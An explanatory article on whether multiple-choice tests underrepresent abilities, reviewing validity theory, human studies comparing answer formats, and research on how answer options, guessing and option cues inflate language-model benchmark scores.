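# Do multiple-choice tests underrepresent what AI systems can do?

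## What does it mean for a test to underrepresent an ability?

Construct underrepresentation is a term from educational measurement for a test's failure to cover important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. A music exam that asks only about notation underrepresents musicianship, because nobody who takes it plays a note. Educational researchers have long suspected multiple-choice tests of this fault, and the same suspicion now falls on tests of artificial intelligence (AI), many of which use multiple-choice questions. The concern is easiest to see with spatial reasoning and agentic ability. Spatial reasoning means working out positions, shapes, views, rotations and routes. Agentic ability means reaching a goal through many actions, using feedback from an environment and correcting one's own errors. Both seem to consist largely in producing something, such as a route or a sequence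 of actions, while a multiple-choice question requires only choosing an answer.

Most of the AI systems discussed here are language models, which are programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text a user gives them. This lets them answer questions and write essays and computer code. A vision-language model takes images as well as text. An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps. At each step it takes an action, such as running a command or clicking a button, and uses the result to choose the next one. Researchers compare these systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring.

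A multiple-choice item has a question, called the stem, and a fixed list of options. The correct option is the key, and the others are distractors, which should look plausible to someone who doesn't know the subject. For example, the stem might be "How does heavy rain change a car's stopping distance?", with "It gets longer" as the key and "It gets shorter" and "It stays the same" as distractors. Benchmark makers like these items because grading them is cheap and objective. A program compares the chosen letter with the key, and any two graders reach the same result. The main alternative is free response, in which the examinee writes an answer without seeing options. A person or another program then has to decide whether an answer like "you need more road to stop" is correct.

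### What a score is evidence of

People can't observe mathematical ability, anxiety or driving skill directly, so they infer them from behaviour, such as marks on an answer sheet. Psychologists call the ability or trait that a test is meant to measure a construct. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, built much of the modern theory of test validity on the gap between the observed behaviour and the construct. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) treats a test as one of many possible indicators of a construct, and never as its definition.

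Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a test score. Messick proposed a similar definition in a 1989 handbook chapter, as does the field's main reference document, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American organisations publish jointly: AERA (the American Educational Research Association), NCME (the National Council on Measurement in Education) and the American Psychological Association. The 2014 edition is still current, but the three organisations appointed a revision committee in June 2024, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). In 2026, AERA and NCME were still holding sessions to hear members' reactions to proposed changes.

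On this definition, validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test. The same answer sheets from a written driving test may strongly support the claim that people who pass know the rules of the road, but offer very little support for the claim that they can drive. Messick adds that scores depend on the people who take the test and on the setting, as well as on the questions, so researchers need to check whether a score keeps its meaning each time a different population takes the test.

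Some measurement theorists object that the definition combines two questions: what a score means, and whether anyone should use it for a given purpose. A score could mean exactly what the test's makers say and still be a poor basis for a decision. Shepard (2016) defends the definition as a hard-won consensus. In her view, interpretation and use belong in a single concept because the context of use shapes a test's design from the start, so researchers studying validity should ask whether a test is adequate for specific purposes. This disagreement matters less for answer formats than it might seem to, because under either view it is a problem to read the score on a test that omits half of an ability as a measure of the whole ability.

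### Too narrow and too broad

Messick names construct underrepresentation as one of two major threats to the meaning of a score. It occurs when a test is too narrow to cover what it is meant to measure. For example, a questionnaire underrepresents anxiety if it covers racing hearts and sweating palms but leaves out worried thoughts.

A test can contain a question on every chapter of a textbook and still be too narrow, if it never requires the examinee to set up a problem, plan an approach or notice a mistake. Messick distinguishes coverage of content from coverage of processes, the mental steps by which people arrive at their answers. Experts can catch gaps in content by reading the questions. To establish that a test covers processes, Messick also wants evidence that examinees actually go through those steps, which researchers can gather by having people think aloud, tracking their eye movements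 or timing them on parts of a task. A multiple-choice test may have gaps in its coverage of processes, because adding answer choices to a question does not change its topic but may replace the work of producing an answer with the work of comparing four options.

Construct-irrelevant variance makes a test too broad. Variance measures how much scores differ between examinees, and some of those differences have causes other than the construct. Messick distinguishes two kinds. Construct-irrelevant difficulty lowers scores, as when a science test is written so densely that poor readers fail questions even though they know the science. Construct-irrelevant easiness raises scores, as when a clue in the wording or format gives away the answer, or when a reading test uses a passage that some pupils already know well.

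A test's format can by itself produce score differences between people who know the same number of answers. Suppose two people each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, every question has four options, and wrong answers aren't penalized. One person leaves the remaining 40 blank and scores 60. The other guesses blindly and can expect to score 60 + 40/4 = 70. The expected ten-point difference comes from willingness to guess. If the guesser can also rule out one obviously wrong option in each of those 40 questions, the expected score rises to a little over 73.

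Messick says that both threats operate in all assessments, and he warns against exempting performance assessments, in which examinees carry out realistic tasks. Such tasks take a long time, so a test can include only a few, and these may sample less of a field than a hundred short questions do. Realistic settings also contain clues that may be irrelevant to the construct. Replacing a multiple-choice test with a more realistic one may therefore add depth but cover less of the field, which is a different form of underrepresentation.

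What counts as irrelevant depends on how broadly one defines the construct, and Messick concedes that people will disagree about this. In his example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas might well contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge. But the same skill is a proper part of "mathematical power", a broader ability described in the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics' 1989 standards.

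Anyone who wants to defend a narrow test can define the construct more narrowly. They can say that a multiple-choice test measures the ability to recognise correct answers, and that it covers that ability very well. This defence is fair as long as everyone then reads the score as a measure of recognition. It no longer holds when people report the same score under a broader name, such as "spatial reasoning" or "driving ability". So the first step in assessing any claim of underrepresentation is to establish what ability people take the score to measure.

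### From performance to decision

Michael Kane, an American measurement theorist, made validity more like a procedure. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), he treated the interpretation of a test as an argument that leads from scores to statements or actions. Validating the interpretation means checking, step by step, whether that argument is plausible. The later version of his scheme has four steps, which *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to it, labels scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. A written driving test with forty multiple-choice questions can illustrate each step.

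Scoring turns a candidate's performance into a number, on the assumption that the number captures the key aspects of that performance. *Validation of educational assessments* lists the wording of items and the choice of response options among the things to check. A wrong answer key would break the inference from performance to score. An obvious clue in the options would weaken it, because a candidate could rule out the wrong options without knowing the answer and still get credit for knowing it.

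Generalisation is the step from a candidate's score on these forty questions to the score they could expect across all the similar questions the examiners might equally have set. Kane calls that larger pool the universe of generalisation. Testers support this step by sampling topics sensibly, asking enough questions, and checking statistically whether candidates who do well on some questions also do well on the rest.

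Extrapolation is the inference from the expected score to ability outside the test. According to *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on*, Kane contrasts the universe of generalisation with a wider target domain, which includes any possible task related to the trait. For driving, the target domain includes merging onto a motorway and stopping for a child who runs into the street. The final step, implications, uses the result to decide whether to let the candidate move on towards a licence.

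A mismatch of format mainly weakens extrapolation, which in this case is the inference from the test score to driving on the road. Every question in the driving test's universe of generalisation comes with options, so a candidate who is good at working with options will do well on all of them. Scores agree from one set of forty questions to the next, and generalisation looks excellent. Another hundred questions of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the expected score, but would not make that score a better guide to how the candidate drives. So high reliability, the consistency of scores across questions or occasions, does not answer a complaint about format.

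Strength at one step cannot make up for weakness at another. In *Validity Evidence for Assessments*, Lane (1999) quotes Crooks, Kane and Cohen for the principle that the whole argument is only as strong as its weakest link. Crooks, Kane and Cohen divide the chain more finely, into eight stages from administration to impact, each with its own threats. Multiple-choice tests tend to be strong at scoring and generalisation, which are also the steps that testers can most easily support with numbers.

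### The written driving test

A written driving test overstates the ability of someone who passes it but cannot drive, and understates the ability of a good driver who fails it because of poor reading. These two errors have different causes, as a little arithmetic shows.

Suppose that driving ability A is half knowledge of the rules, K, and half control of the car, C, each on a scale from 0 to 100, so that A = (K + C)/2. The written test picks up only K, together with an irrelevant amount r, which is negative for a poor reader and positive for someone who exploits clues in the options. The score is then S = K + r, and the error, for anyone who reads S as a measure of driving ability, is

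S − A = (K − C)/2 + r.

The term (K − C)/2 is the error caused by underrepresentation, because the test leaves out control of the car. It is positive for people who know the rules better than they handle the car, so their scores are too high. It is negative for people with the opposite profile, so their scores are too low. The term r is the construct-irrelevant part of the error. Four invented candidates show how the two terms combine.

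| Candidate | Rules (K) | Control (C) | Ability (A) | Irrelevant part (r) | Written score (S) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has studied the manual, barely driven | 90 | 30 | 60 | 0 | 90 | +30 |
| Practised driver, hazy on the rules | 50 | 90 | 70 | 0 | 50 | −20 |
| Practised driver, knows the rules, reads poorly | 80 | 90 | 85 | −40 | 40 | −45 |
| Good on rules, middling at the wheel, reads slowly | 90 | 60 | 75 | −15 | 75 | 0 |

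The test leaves out control of the car for all four people, but the direction of the error in their scores varies. The practised driver who is unsure of the rules has no trouble reading, but scores too low because the test gives no chance to show the stronger half of the ability. Messick has this case in mind when he argues that low scores should not occur because an assessment lacks something that would have let people show their competence. The poor reader loses some points in the same way, but far more because of the reading. The slow reader in the last row gets exactly the right score because two faults cancel, so an examiner who looked only at the accuracy of that score would conclude that the test was fine.

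A test that leaves out part of an ability does not necessarily produce scores that are too low or too high.

If most candidates in a group have read the manual but few have practised, a written driving test overstates their average driving ability. If knowledge and control rise together because people learn both in the same lessons, the test may rank candidates quite well even though it involves no driving. An examiner could even use it to predict road performance with some success, but the prediction would fail for a candidate who had learned one without the other, for example by memorising the question bank.

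Averaging the two halves is a simplification, and a dangerous one on real roads, because it lets strength in one skill compensate for weakness in another. Messick thinks testers examine this property of ordinary total scores too little. Many licensing authorities avoid the problem by requiring applicants to pass a road test separately.

The two claims also need different evidence. To show that the written test leaves out control of the car, a critic needs only the question paper and a definition of driving ability. To show that the scores are too high or too low, and for whom, the critic has to measure the same candidates in another way and compare the results. A road test would do, though a nervous candidate may drive worse than usual beside an examiner. If only the answer format is in doubt, researchers can make a closer comparison by giving people the same questions with and without the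 options.

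## What happens when people answer the same questions with and without options?

Researchers have compared multiple choice with free response in more than a hundred studies of pupils, students and doctors. They look for a format effect, a change in scores, rankings or measured ability that comes from the answer format alone. The cleanest comparisons use stem-equivalent items, which are the same question written in both formats. Researchers can then check whether people rank in the same order in both formats, and how many more points they score when they can see the options.

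### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

To check whether the two formats rank people similarly, researchers compute the correlation (r) between people's scores in each. It is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Even two tests of the same ability fall short of 1 in practice, because every score contains some noise from lucky guesses, headaches or strict markers. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that does not come from noise.

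The standard correction, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose a multiple-choice test has a reliability of 0.90 and a free-response test has a reliability of 0.75. Even if both tests measured the same thing, their scores could correlate at no more than about 0.82, the square root of 0.90 × 0.75. If their scores correlate at 0.80, that is about 97% of the maximum.

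The accuracy of the corrected correlation depends on the reliability estimates used to calculate it. If the free-response test's true reliability were 0.85, the corrected correlation would be 0.91. Researchers who underestimate reliability therefore make the formats look more alike than they are. A correlation also doesn't show whether scores are higher in one format than the other. If options added exactly 15 points to everyone's score, the two formats would still correlate perfectly.

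### Do the two formats rank people alike?

Michael Rodriguez, an educational psychologist, pooled the available correlations between multiple-choice and open-ended scores in 2003 and corrected them for unreliability. Hift (2014), in *Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place*, gives Rodriguez's averages as 0.92 when both formats used the same question stems and 0.85 when the items differed. Squaring these correlations shows that the two sets of scores share about 85% of their variance in the first case and 72% in the second. So some of the disagreement between multiple-choice and essay scores arises because the tests ask different things.

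*Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results* (Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner, 2023) is the largest recent synthesis. It combined 102 studies, of which 34 reported correlations between the formats. The average uncorrected correlation was 0.67, the same as Rodriguez's uncorrected figure. Multiple-choice scores correlated at 0.80 with scores on free-response questions that needed only a short written answer, but at only 0.46 with essay scores.

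Essays are hard to mark consistently, and that noise explains part of the low correlation, but probably not all of it. If the essays had a reliability of only 0.50 and the multiple-choice tests 0.90, correcting for the noise would raise the correlation from 0.46 to 0.69, still well below 1.

Unlike Rodriguez, Breuer and colleagues found no significant difference in correlation between stem-equivalent and other items. This is weak evidence against his finding, because uncorrected correlations also vary with the reliability of the tests. The counts behind the comparison are also odd, because about four-fifths of the 34 studies used different stems, but only 12 of the 98 correlations appear under that heading.

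Their synthesis gives separate correlations for mathematics (0.85), knowledge of particular subjects (0.65), and reading and writing (0.64). They had too few results to give one for visual processing, the category that would include tests of mental rotation in people.

### Evidence from large examinations

The Advanced Placement (AP) programme offers university-level courses in American high schools. Many of its exams have a multiple-choice section and a free-response section, so thousands of people take both on the same day. Researchers have studied the results using factor analysis, a method for working out how few underlying abilities could account for the correlations among the questions.

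Bennett, Rock and Wang (1991), in *Equivalence of Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items*, studied the AP computer science exam. They compared a model in which each format measured its own ability with one in which both formats measured the same ability. They split the candidates at random into two halves, and the single-ability model gave the most economical fit in each half. Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *How Unidimensional Are Tests Comprising Both Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items?*, found that the free-response sections of computer science and chemistry tests mostly measured the same proficiency as the multiple-choice sections. But answers to the free-response questions also had a little in common with each other that the shared proficiency could not explain.

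Agreement is weaker in other subjects. *Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests* lists corrected correlations for ten AP exams, most with 20,000 candidates. Hift reports similar figures from Lissitz and colleagues, who used factor analysis on American high-school assessments.

| Examination | Correlation between formats | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AP Physics B, 2008 | 0.96 | *Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests* |
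| High-school algebra and biology | 0.94 | Lissitz and colleagues |
| AP history (five exams), 2008–2010 | 0.89 to 0.92 | *Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests* |
| High-school US government | 0.83 | Lissitz and colleagues |
| AP English Language, 2009 and 2010 | 0.81 | *Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests* |
| AP English Literature, 2009 and 2010 | 0.77 to 0.78 | *Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests* |
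| High-school English | 0.74 | Lissitz and colleagues |

A correlation of 0.77 leaves about 40% of the variance unshared, which is enough to affect results. *Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests* also reports that using a grading method that allowed the formats to measure partly different abilities raised the estimated share of correctly classified candidates by more than four percentage points in English Literature, but only 0.3 points in Physics B.

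The AP figures do not isolate the effect of format, because the two sections ask different questions. A candidate in English Literature answers about 55 multiple-choice questions and three free-response ones. The free-response section requires extended writing, which some good readers do badly.

Bridgeman (1993) came closer to isolating the effect of format in *A Comparison of Open-Ended and Multiple-Choice Question Formats for the Quantitative Section*, which used mathematics questions from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test that many American graduate schools use for admission. He removed the options and had examinees enter their answers on a machine-readable grid. Although individual questions behaved differently in the two formats, total scores had "remarkably similar" patterns of correlation with other test scores and with undergraduate grades. He found no significant sign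 that changing the format favoured either sex or any of four ethnic groups.

Providing options can change whether someone gets a question right. Someone who makes a slip and calculates 12, but finds only 8, 10, 14 and 16 among the options, knows to try again. Without options, the same person writes down 12 and loses the mark. If 12 is one of the distractors, the person gets no such warning. How much the options help therefore depends on which wrong answers the question writer included. Over a whole section, these differences can even out, so that people rank in much the same order with or without options.

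Results from schoolchildren are similar. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) analysed two international studies, PIRLS for reading and TIMSS for mathematics. In the German samples, multiple-choice and free-response scores both correlated with school grades at about 0.5, and the correlations differed by no more than 0.02 between formats. Multiple-choice questions measured reading more precisely near the average, while free-response questions were more reliable for very weak and very strong readers.

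Both formats can rank people in the same order even though people work differently on each. O'Neil and Brown (1997), in *Differential Effects of Question Formats in Math Assessment on Metacognition and Affect*, questioned 1,032 eighth-graders after they had answered mathematics questions in each format. The pupils used more strategies on the open-ended questions but checked their own work less. Messick wanted this kind of evidence about mental processes, which a correlation between total scores can't provide.

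### How much do options raise scores?

People score higher when they can see options. Across 81 studies, Breuer and colleagues found an average gap of 0.65 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an average free-response score would fall at about the 26th percentile of multiple-choice scores. The gap was smaller for items with the same question stem in both formats (0.52) than for other items (0.88). For true-false questions, where a blind guess is right half the time, the gap was 1.51, though that estimate rests on only five results. They also found statistical signs that studies with striking results may have been more likely to be published, so the true average gap may be somewhat smaller.

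The size of this gap barely predicts whether the two formats rank people alike. Breuer and colleagues had both the gap and the correlation between formats for 39 comparisons, and the two were unrelated (r = −0.03). A test can therefore inflate everyone's scores and still rank people correctly, or rank them incorrectly without inflating scores.

Answer options can lead people to wrong answers as well as right ones. Schuwirth and colleagues (1996) studied both effects in doctors. In positive cueing, a doctor who could not have produced the right answer picks it from the list, perhaps because the name of a half-forgotten disease looks familiar. In negative cueing, a doctor who would have produced the right answer picks a tempting wrong option instead.

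The gap in scores is the rate of positive cueing minus the rate of negative cueing. If seeing the options helps someone on ten questions out of a hundred and misleads them on another ten, their total score stays the same, even though the format changed a fifth of their answers.

van Wijk, Janse and colleagues (2023), in *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*, measured both kinds of cueing in 375 Dutch medical students on two courses. Each student took a practice exam in both formats, and the researchers assigned the order at random. Free-response answers were one to four words long. On a course about diseases of the abdomen, students who began with multiple choice averaged 70.0% on it, while those who began with short answers averaged 51.6% on those. On a course about metabolism the corresponding figures were 71.2% and 57.0%.

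Blind guessing accounts for much of the gap, but probably not all of it. Each multiple-choice question on the abdomen course had four options, so students who knew 51.6% of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest would have gained 12.1 points and reached about 64%. The actual average was 70%. Recognising the right answer or ruling out wrong ones could explain the other six points.

Students who took the short-answer version first went from wrong to right on a median of about 20% of the questions when the options appeared, including lucky guesses, and from right to wrong on a median of about 4%. Such negative cueing was rare overall but common on particular questions. On one metabolism question, 38.5% of the students who saw the options first got it wrong with the options and right without them.

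The order of the formats also affected scores. On the metabolism course, students who had already seen the options averaged 72.3% on the short-answer questions, compared with 57.0% for those who took the short-answer questions first. Students had apparently learned or remembered answers from the options. Studies that give everyone the multiple-choice version first can therefore miss most of the difference between formats.

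Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023), in *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions*, avoided this problem by never showing anyone the same question twice. They made short-answer versions of 100 professionally written questions from the American medical licensing exam by removing the options. They then included two questions in each format in the papers of students sitting a real internal medicine exam. The short-answer versions were generally harder, took much longer, and separated strong students from weak ones slightly better. Mee and colleagues conclude that the formats are interchangeable, though short answers may be preferable when it matters that the examinee generates the answer.

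That comparison used only 71 of the 100 questions. Three physicians read samples of the students' answers and dropped the questions that had become too ambiguous without options. For instance, "Which of the following is the best next step in diagnosis?" is clear enough above a list of five laboratory tests, because students can see what kind of answer is expected. Without the list, a student can defend a scan, a biopsy or another look at the patient's history.

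### When producing possibilities is the skill

In the 1970s, researchers at the Educational Testing Service built a test called Formulating Hypotheses, in which examinees find possible explanations for a research result. Carlson, Frederiksen and Ward (1978), in *Construct Validity of Free-Response and Machine Scorable Versions of a Test*, gave it to 172 final-year psychology students who planned to go to graduate school. The students first answered six items in their own words, then eight that a machine could score. The researchers scored the hypotheses for quality, for number and for how many were unusual. The journal version is Ward, Frederiksen and Carlson (1980).

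Even after correction for unreliability, the correlations were too low for the two versions to count as equivalent, and they were lowest for the number of hypotheses. The students had also taken tests of divergent production, the ability to come up with many different ideas. Only the number of hypotheses that students wrote in their own words was related to this ability. Carlson and colleagues concluded that the machine-scored version would add little to what GRE scores already showed, while the free-response version would add information about divergent production.

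In both versions, however, quality scores correlated substantially with reasoning, mental flexibility and knowledge of psychology. The number of freely written hypotheses was also related to a personality factor covering anxiety and maladjustment, so it may have measured more than scientific skill. The machine-scored version underrepresented scientific thinking if that includes having many ideas as well as judging them, as most scientists would probably say it does.

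Ward (1981), in *A Comparison of Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Forms of Verbal Aptitude Tests*, found a similar divide within ordinary vocabulary and reasoning questions. He gave people sentence completion, antonym and analogy questions in a multiple-choice format and in three formats that required them to produce answers. Format affected the pattern of correlations only for analogies that asked for several answers to each question.

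In most of these results, the two formats rank people similarly when a question has one well-defined answer, and differently when the skill being tested is coming up with possibilities. A mathematics problem has the same answer whether or not it is listed, so someone who can solve it will usually succeed in both formats. But when a question lists hypotheses, examinees only have to choose among them instead of coming up with their own.

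Some results don't fit the simple condition. Free-response questions in AP Computer Science require candidates to write programs, which can usually take many good forms, so the formats should diverge there. But a single ability accounted for scores on both. History essays also leave plenty of room for different arguments, yet the correlations between formats in AP history are around 0.9. Traub and Fisher (1977), in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, gave 199 eighth-graders the same questions in three formats. They found the formats equivalent for mathematical reasoning but found weak evidence of a difference for verbal comprehension, even though nobody had to come up with a stream of ideas there.

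Bennett and colleagues suggest two explanations for their result. The multiple-choice and free-response questions may require some of the same mental processes, or a one-year course may give students too little time to become much better at one skill than another. If the second explanation is right, the high correlation depends on how the students learned. People who had learned programming in other ways, such as by reading about it without writing code, might not show it.

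Even when production is part of the skill, the formats diverge only if test takers differ in how well they produce answers in ways that their knowledge doesn't explain. Psychology students varied in how many hypotheses they could think of, and this had little to do with their scores on the machine-scored version. Candidates in AP Computer Science, by contrast, had learned to read and write programs in the same lessons.

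The evidence that the two formats agree is also biased. To compare the same questions with and without options, researchers need questions that still make sense without them, and these tend to have one clear answer. Mee and colleagues dropped the questions for which students could defend many answers, and van Wijk and colleagues chose existing metabolism questions that a student could answer with the options covered. Such studies provide good evidence about questions with a single answer, but they have mostly excluded the questions on which the formats would be most likely to disagree.

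Hift is more favourable to multiple choice, arguing that a well-written question can demand as much reasoning as an essay. In an example from his own field, a young woman has nosebleeds, swollen lymph nodes, a rash of small purple spots and very few platelets, and the candidate must choose the most urgent treatment from five drugs or infusions. The question doesn't name her illness, so the candidate has to work out that she probably has HIV, and that her immune system is destroying her platelets, before the list is much help.

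Hift's example makes it hard to argue that multiple-choice questions test only memory. Free-response questions don't necessarily test higher-level thinking better, either. Palmer and Devitt, whose work Hift reviews, examined a carefully prepared medical final and found that more than half of its multiple-choice questions tested higher-level thinking, compared with a quarter of its short structured essay questions. But in Hift's example, the candidate must produce the diagnosis but can choose the treatment from a list. A doctor on a ward also has to think of the possible treatments and notice that one of them is urgent.

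Hift also discusses a study of school science by Hee-Sun Lee and colleagues that fits this worry. Pupils who connected ideas well in written explanations tended to score highly on multiple-choice questions, but high multiple-choice scorers did not always write good explanations. Hift gives the result limited weight because the multiple-choice questions varied in form and difficulty and the researchers had little control over the test conditions.

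### Does the format change what schools teach?

Norman Frederiksen, who worked on the hypothesis test, thought multiple-choice tests might do the most harm in classrooms. In *The Real Test Bias* (1984), he argued that cheap, efficient tests replace other kinds, and that teachers and students then concentrate on what the tests reward. Multiple-choice questions suit well-structured problems, which have a clear goal and a definite answer. Most of the important problems outside school are not like that, so he feared schools would neglect them.

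Frederiksen's best-known example came from the US Navy during the Second World War. A school for gunner's mates taught largely through lectures and tested its students with written questions. He and his colleagues introduced tests in which students had to take guns apart and service them. Few students did well at first. Although nobody had ordered a change in the curriculum, the instructors soon replaced much of the lecturing with practice on the guns, and performance improved.

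The change in the Navy story, from written questions to practical work, is much larger than removing four options from a question. Evidence on the smaller change is mixed. In a 1971 study that Hift describes, Hakstian told students to expect different types of exam and found no difference in how much they prepared, how they prepared or how well they did. Some later studies found that students preparing for multiple choice relied more on surface learning, while others found no such link. Hift thinks students respond mainly to whether they expect an exam to require facts or understanding, and that their own study habits matter more than the format. Much of Frederiksen's argument is consistent with this view, since a school that tests only definite answers may well lead its students to expect only those.

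Correlations between formats are a poor way to detect this kind of harm. If schools stopped teaching pupils to form hypotheses and every pupil became equally worse at it, their ranking would stay the same, and scores on the two formats could correlate as closely as before.

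## How do answer options raise an AI system's score?

Language models, like students, score higher when they can see the options. They are also easier to experiment on, because a model that starts a new conversation has no memory of the last one. Dutch medical students did better on the short-answer version if they had already seen the options, but researchers can give a model the same question with and without options, in either order, without this effect. They can also show it the options without the question.

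### Choosing and producing

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe free response and multiple choice formally in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Q is a question, and A_Q is the set of all its correct answers, including every acceptable wording. In free response, the model receives only Q, and its response R is correct if it belongs to that set (R ∈ A_Q). In multiple choice, the model receives Q with one correct answer, a, and several wrong ones, and its response is correct only if R = a.

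On a multiple-choice question, a model only has to tell the right answer from the wrong ones, and it can often do this without being able to produce the right answer itself. A model that can't name the capital of Burkina Faso might still pick Ouagadougou from a list that also contains Paris, Lima and Tokyo.

Chandak and colleagues compare choosing an option and producing an answer with verification, or deciding whether a single proposed answer is correct. Anyone who could verify perfectly could also choose perfectly, by checking the options one at a time. The reverse doesn't hold, because someone choosing can rely on the guarantee that one option is right. Producing an answer is usually harder than verifying one when only one answer is correct, because there are so many possible wrong ones. It gets easier as the number of correct answers grows, as when the task is to write down any odd number.

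So options don't necessarily make a task easier, but they did on the two benchmarks where Chandak and colleagues compared all three tasks: MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored near the top of the scale when they chose from options, but even models with 32 billion scored only around 60% when they had to produce the answers.

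### Blind guessing

The simplest way to gain from options is to guess. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and measured how much the models gained beyond this. They call the extra gain exploitation, E. If a question has k options, A_MC is the model's accuracy with options and A_FT its accuracy in free text, then

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

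Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly when given four options and 60% without them. Blind guessing on the other 40% would raise its score to only 70%, so guessing doesn't explain the remaining 20 percentage points. This remainder is E = (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20.

Many studies use an older correction for guessing, (A_MC − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k), which puts blind guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1. With this correction, the 90% score becomes 86.7%, which is 26.7 points above the free-response score. With four options, gaps on this scale are always a third larger than Raman and colleagues' E, so figures from the two formulas aren't directly comparable.

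Both formulas give a net gain, with any negative cueing already subtracted.

Test makers can make guessing nearly worthless by adding options. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini models stayed reliable with a hundred options. Two other models, HyperCLOVA X Think and EXAONE 4.0, were nearly perfect on short lists but lost roughly 70 points in the hardest conditions. Fewer lucky guesses can't explain a drop that large, because even a model that guessed every answer would lose only 24 points going from four options to a hundred. Short lists must have helped these models in other ways, although searching through a hundred options is also harder in itself.

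### Cues among the options

Some correct answers can be identified by how they differ from the other options. In a biology question that Chandak and colleagues found in MMLU-Pro, the correct answer lists six parts of a cell, while each of the nine wrong options lists three. In a chemistry question, the correct answer is "0" and every other option has a unit after the number.

To find out how common such cues are, they ran a choices-only test, in which a model is given the options but not the question. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, then tested it on items that were not in its training data.

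| Benchmark | Subject | Blind guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 academic and professional subjects | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level knowledge | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | Common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |

On MMMU-Pro, the model received neither the question nor the image. MMLU-Pro has ten options where MMLU has four, which cuts the chance that a blind guess is right by more than half, yet the options-only score did not fall. One likely reason is that a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote the extra wrong answers for MMLU-Pro, and machine-written wrong answers may have a recognisable style.

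These results show that the cues exist, but not that an ordinary model uses them, because Chandak and colleagues trained their model specifically to find them. Without that training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, which is above chance but well below the 41% it scored after training. A model that sees the question and knows the answer may also not need the cues.

Some newer models can pick up cues in the answer options without special training. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, started with 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's qualifying exam for appeal court judges. He removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, could usually answer from the options alone. When the models saw only the options for the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro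 scored 49.3%.

Ovcharov also corrected for models that favour a particular letter. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% with the question hidden, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was the correct answer to 29% of the questions. He subtracted the score each model's letter preference would earn by itself. That left GPT-5.6 with an advantage of 26.5 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 24.0 and Llama with half a point. Of the 18 models not involved in the filtering, only four kept more than about three points.

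A strong model may be noticing which option uses the wording of the law. For example, one question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option is "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first uses the Civil Code's wording, so anyone who knows the code well has a reason to prefer it before reading the question. Ovcharov found no sign that the models scored well because they had memorised the exam, which is public. He ran the same test on LEXam, a set of Swiss law questions with options such as "i and iii" that refer to statements in the question. GPT-5.6 scored 22.8%, slightly below chance, because such options mean nothing without the question.

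It's debatable whether answering correctly from the options alone is always a flaw. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from three benchmarks and read samples of the reasoning that some models wrote before answering. On ARC, a set of school science questions, GPT-5 got 55.7% right without the questions. Some of the reasoning was shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but models often tried to work out the missing question. When they did this on ARC, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time if they chose the right option and 9% if they chose a wrong one.

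Balepur and colleagues argue that reconstructing a question and then answering it is a real skill. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in benchmarks, follows this view. It flags an item only if models can solve it from the options alone and the question they infer differs from the original. This is a sensible way to find badly written items, but it helps less in judging whether a score is too high, because people who ask a chatbot a question rarely supply a list containing the answer.

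### Elimination and working backwards

A model that sees the question can also rule out some options and guess among the rest, which takes some knowledge. In one reasoning sample that Balepur and colleagues quote, the model rejects options in which spiders eat grass and rabbits eat mice. Points earned this way are evidence of some knowledge of food chains, but less than the model would need to write a correct one.

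A model can work backwards by trying each option in the problem. Suppose the problem is to find the number x that satisfies x³ + x = 130, and the options are 3, 4, 5 and 6. A model can try each one and find that 125 + 5 = 130, without knowing how to solve the equation. It needs at most three checks, because if three options fail, the fourth must be right. Raman and colleagues report that models used such "plug-and-chug" tactics on their earlier benchmark of economic reasoning.

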